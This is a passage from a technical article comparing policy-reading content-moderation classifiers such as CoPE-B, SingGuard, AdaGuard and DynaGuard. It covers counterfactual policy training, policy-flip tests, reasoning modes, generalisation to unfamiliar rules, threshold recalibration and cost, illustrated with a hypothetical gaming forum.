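| Violence | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

CoPE-B scores lower than GPT-5.4 on hate speech and much higher on violence, but its lead on average depends on toxicity, for which Zentropi used a policy it calls unique. Without toxicity, both models average 0.81. CoPE-B's lead over gpt-oss-safeguard-20b comes almost entirely from toxicity and violence. On the other five topics, the two guards' averages are within a point of each other.

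The tests for those two topics also seem small. Zentropi doesn't give their size, but every recall figure for violence is consistent with a set of 39 violations, and every figure for toxicity with a set of 33. With 39 violations, a recall of 79% has a margin of error of about 13 points.

Zentropi, which developed CoPE-B, also wrote the test's policies and produced its labels through four rounds of relabelling with help from language models. The training and test sets share no texts or policies, but CoPE-B has trained on thousands of labels produced in the same way, and its competitors have not. The fairest comparison may be with the Gemma 4 model that CoPE-B started from, which scored 0.76 in one pass without any of this training. Training on the contradictory examples therefore added about 5 points on Zentropi's test. Even without that training, the general-purpose Gemma 4 model did about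 as well answering immediately as OpenAI's guard did with reasoning.

### Counterfactual policies

Most of CoPE's policy variants are handwritten. Software can also edit the rules and work out the new labels, which produces many more contradictions.

*SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, describes a family of guards for text and images trained partly on edited policies. The training pipeline widens or narrows an existing rule, adds an exemption, or changes what evidence of intent the rule requires, then relabels the same content under the edited policy. The label may flip in either direction or stay the same. The unchanged cases matter because a student trained only on flips could learn to reverse its verdict whenever the policy looked unfamiliar. The pipeline also varies whether the student sees the whole policy, a few rules, a single rule or a rewritten summary, so that the student can't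 rely on a rule's title or position.

A second method varies the behaviour as well as the policy. It comes from *AdaGuard*, a guard from China's National University of Defense Technology and Fudan University that is unrelated to Capital One's guard of the same name. This guard checks what AI agents do with tools such as email. Its policy counterfactuals change a permission, threshold or exception and keep the agent's actions fixed. Its behavioural counterfactuals keep the policy fixed and change a fact, such as whether the agent had authorisation or whether its attempt succeeded. In the forum example, a policy counterfactual would pair the free-aimbot link with two policies, and a behavioural one would pair the new policy with a link to an aimbot and a link to a texture pack.

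The new labels can be wrong if a language model judges every edited case. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this for images by separating facts from rules. Three models record facts about each image, such as whether it shows a real weapon or a medical setting, and a majority vote settles each fact. Each policy is a short program that computes the label from those facts.

The forum could record whether a post offers a cheat, names a price, links to a free download or introduces a buyer to a seller. Once it has those facts for 50,000 posts, it can, without running the teacher again, compute labels for any policy that uses them. The method fails when a new rule depends on a fact the forum didn't record.

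### The policy-flip test

A policy-flip test checks whether a guard uses its policy, which an ordinary F1 score can't show. The guard classifies the same content under two policies that require opposite verdicts, and it gets credit only if both verdicts are right. A guard that ignores the policy gives the same verdict twice and scores zero, even if it flags everything and so has an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test.

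Suppose the forum tests a policy-reading classifier on four posts with a threshold of 0.5. The scores are invented.

| Post | Old policy | Old policy plus the ban on free links | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Free aimbot, grab it here" with a link | 0.10 | 0.84 | Correct flip |
| "No need to pay for an aimbot, this works" with a link | 0.22 | 0.41 | Missed flip |
| Link to a free texture pack | 0.04 | 0.63 | False flip |
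| Private aimbot for 15 euros a month | 0.97 | 0.98 | Correctly unchanged |

Only the first two posts should flip, and only the first did, so the flip score is 50%. The second post's score moved in the right direction but didn't cross the threshold. If the forum raised the threshold to 0.9 to limit false alarms, the first post would fail too, so the test should use the same threshold the forum will use in service. The last two posts are controls. The result for the texture pack suggests that the classifier is treating the new rule as a general ban on free links.

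If the guard is right on a fraction a of the cases under one policy and b under the other, its flip score lies between a + b − 1 and the smaller of a and b. If both are 90%, the flip score can be anywhere from 80% to 90%. If both are 60%, it could be as low as 20%.

Song and colleagues built a test of this kind with 2,000 cases from 265 images. A 3-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner for images had an F1 of 59.2 and a flip score of 3.2. The flip score was 45.5 for GPT-5.4, 50.6 for Gemini 3 Flash and 72.1 for the 7-billion-parameter PolicyShiftGuard. PolicyShiftGuard answered in about five tokens and 164 milliseconds, but it had been trained on policies from the same project.

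To achieve this, the researchers added a term to the loss that acts directly on the pair:

$$\max\big(0,\; m - [\,s(x, p_{\text{block}}) - s(x, p_{\text{allow}})\,]\big)$$

Here s is the model's score for "unsafe". The penalty disappears once the score under the stricter policy exceeds the score under the looser one by the margin m. With this term, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 of 76.9. When trained on the same extra pairs without the term, it averaged 59.2, lower than the 72.9 it had before training on them. That drop is odd, since the ordinary loss on contradictory pairs already rewards a student for reading the policy, and the settings may have suited one version better. Still, a forum that trains on such pairs should check the flip score before and after training.

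### Direct answers and reasoned ones

Several of these guards can answer immediately or reason first. SingGuard also has a hybrid mode, which reasons only when its first verdict is uncertain. The researchers tested all three modes on 2,000 examples in four equal groups. In one group, only a newly added rule banned the content, and in another, the rule that had banned the content was removed. The table shows accuracy in percent.

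| Model | Ban added | Ban removed | All four groups | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model | 38.0 | 73.8 | 64.7 | – |
| SingGuard, fast | 54.2 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 0.43 |
| SingGuard, hybrid | 56.3 | 71.1 | 73.8 | 0.67 |
| SingGuard, slow | 57.0 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 7.28 |

The fast mode's lead over the general model was about three quarters as large as the slow mode's. The hybrid mode made up most of the remaining difference and took a quarter of a second longer on average. It probably works because it takes its confidence from the first verdict, before reasoning has pushed the probabilities towards 0 or 1.

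The results for the separate groups are less encouraging. Even with reasoning, SingGuard missed 43% of the content that only a new rule banned. It was also slightly worse than the general model at allowing content that was no longer banned. Some of its improvement may therefore come from flagging more content overall.

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained guards on 40,000 examples with custom policies and 40,000 ordinary safety examples. A third of the training examples included reasoning, and a tag at the start of the output determines whether the guard reasons before answering. The teacher, GPT-4o, judged one rule at a time, and the student learned to judge the whole policy at once.

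On DynaBench, the team's own test, the 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard had an F1 of 72.5 in fast mode and 73.1 with reasoning. DynaBench has only 543 examples, so the 0.6-point difference could easily be chance. Over all seven of the team's tests, DynaGuard's F1 was 78.4 in fast mode and 79.7 with reasoning. GuardReasoner, which learned fixed categories, scored 22.0 on DynaBench with reasoning.

This loss is much smaller than the one NVIDIA's fast mode showed on custom policies. As with LPG, the likeliest explanation is that DynaGuard had trained on thousands of other custom policies. Such training may reduce the written reasoning a student needs to apply a new policy.

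Training on reasoning traces may still help a student model. Hoover and colleagues trained two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model on DynaBench data, one with labels only and one with traces followed by reinforcement learning. They scored almost the same on DynaBench, 75.9 for the label-only version and 75.4 for the other. On WildGuard, a safety test unlike the training data, the label-only version scored 53.2 and the other 68.0. Because the second version also had reinforcement learning, the gain can't all be attributed to the traces.

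Song and colleagues found that, after the first stage of training, their models scored lower when they reasoned before answering. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 72.9 when it answered directly and 64.0 when it reasoned first, and the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 65.8 and 61.5. Their test uses only images, and a guard that misreads an image gains little from reasoning about it, so the result may not carry over to text.

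Among very small models, *Railz* (0.6 billion parameters) gets 75% of policy flips right without reasoning, and *Railz-R* gets 78% with it. Railz-R writes its verdict before its reasoning, so the 3-point gain can't come from reasoning before the verdict. It may come from training on reasoning traces, or it may be noise.

The newer AdaGuard always writes an analysis before its verdict, so its results alone can't show whether the analysis improves accuracy. Its developers compared it with Jev, a commercial model that returns one probability per rule. On their own test of agent behaviour, the 8-billion-parameter AdaGuard had an accuracy of 89.5% and Jev 82.4%. On DynaBench, Jev scored 83.6% and AdaGuard 76.8%. Which model is more accurate seems to depend more on the policies each was trained on than on whether it writes an analysis.

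### Rules unlike those in training

The guards' familiarity with the policies explains much of these results. The table shows each guard's accuracy on policies like those it trained on and on less familiar ones.

| Guard | Familiar policies (%) | Less familiar policies (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard, 8 billion | 80.1 (DynaBench) | 64.1 (agent behaviour) |
| AdaGuard, 8 billion | 89.5 (agent behaviour) | 76.8 (DynaBench) |
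| PolicyShiftGuard, 7 billion | 86.3 | 69.9 |

Each guard lost between 13 and 16 points. Harder content may explain some of the loss, but it can't explain all of it, because DynaGuard and AdaGuard swapped ranks between the same two tests. The claim that such a guard can apply any policy therefore needs testing.

Variety in training helps. A 4-billion-parameter model from Hoover and colleagues scored 33.3 on DynaBench when trained only on ordinary safety data and 75.4 after training on DynaBench's own policies. None of CoPE's topics covers cheating in games. The closest is drug sales, which also involves selling something forbidden, and CoPE-B's precision on that topic was only 66%.

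The forum could close some of this gap by training a policy-reading classifier on its own posts. If it wrote 20 variants of its policy and ran the teacher on 50,000 posts under each, the million runs would cost $500 at the invented price used earlier. The human checks would cost more. Later changes to the rules on cheats would be much closer to the policies the student was trained on.

### Long policies and several rules at once

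A classifier that reads the policy with each post may have to process many times more text. With a 500-token policy and a 40-token post, it processes 540 tokens instead of 40. A decoder can avoid most of this work if the policy comes first, because its internal results for the policy are the same for every post and the server can store them. An encoder has to process the policy again each time because its representation of the policy depends on the post.

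Input length is no longer the main constraint. CoPE-B accepts 256,000 tokens, up from 8,000 for its predecessor. But Zentropi warns that a policy that applies several labels at once won't work, so the forum has to run its rules on cheats, slurs and scams separately. DynaGuard and AdaGuard can take many rules together. With 51 to 100 rules, the 8-billion-parameter AdaGuard was still 88.4% accurate on its own test, with the help of an analysis. It identified the exact set of broken rules in 77.2% of those cases.

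Checking one rule at a time is more reliable but normally takes a separate run for each rule. Ant Group's researchers avoid this by placing the content first and attaching each rule to it as a separate branch. An attention mask lets each branch use the content and its own rule but not the other rules, so the model can check the content against every rule independently in one pass. With 30 rules, this made the 2-billion-parameter SingGuard more than five times faster on inputs with images.

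The gain is largest when the content is long. For short forum posts and long rules, storing the results for each rule may take less compute. The two methods conflict because storing results for each rule requires the policy to come before the content, and the other method requires the reverse order.

### Thresholds after a change of model or policy

A new version of a policy-reading classifier can change verdicts even if the policy stays the same. CoPE-B gives more extreme probabilities than the first CoPE, so Zentropi tells users to set their thresholds again on their own traffic. It also recommends adjusting the wording of policies tuned for the old model. On sexual content, precision fell from 98% to 69% and F1 from 0.95 to 0.81 between the two versions. A forum that upgraded without testing could remove many harmless posts.

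A policy edit can have the same effect. The classifier's scores depend on the policy text, so a threshold that gave 1% false positives under the old wording may give 3% under the new one. The forum should therefore repeat the threshold check after each edit, before it starts using the new policy.

CoPE-B's average precision is 0.74, so about a quarter of its flags on the test were wrong. That share would probably be higher on live traffic.

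### When reading the policy beats retraining

A policy-reading classifier has the clearest advantage when one system serves many policies. A company that hosts 500 forums, each with its own rules, would otherwise need 500 classifiers and 500 sets of labels. A policy-reading classifier is also the better choice when the rules change every few weeks, when there are too few labelled posts to train a student, or when a change must take effect the same day. In each case, the new rules should resemble ones the classifier was trained on, and the classifier should pass a flip test on the forum's own posts.

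A fixed classifier is still better for a stable policy with plenty of good labels, especially if the forum needs verdicts within a few milliseconds. It can also learn unwritten conventions that moderators follow, whereas a policy-reading classifier can apply only what the text says and any tendencies left over from its training.

Whether it is cheaper to read the policy at run time or retrain the student depends on the number of posts and how often the policy changes. Suppose a policy-reading classifier costs $0.00005 per post, ten times the invented price of the small student. At a million posts a day, it costs $45 a day more than the student, which adds up to the price of the $2,025 update described earlier after 45 days. If the policy changes more often than every 45 days, reading it is cheaper than retraining.

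The forum can also have the small student handle most posts and send only the 80,000 a day about cheats to the policy-reading classifier. The classifier would then cost $4 a day, compared with $40 for the reasoning guard. Retraining the student on the new rule would save less than $4 a day.
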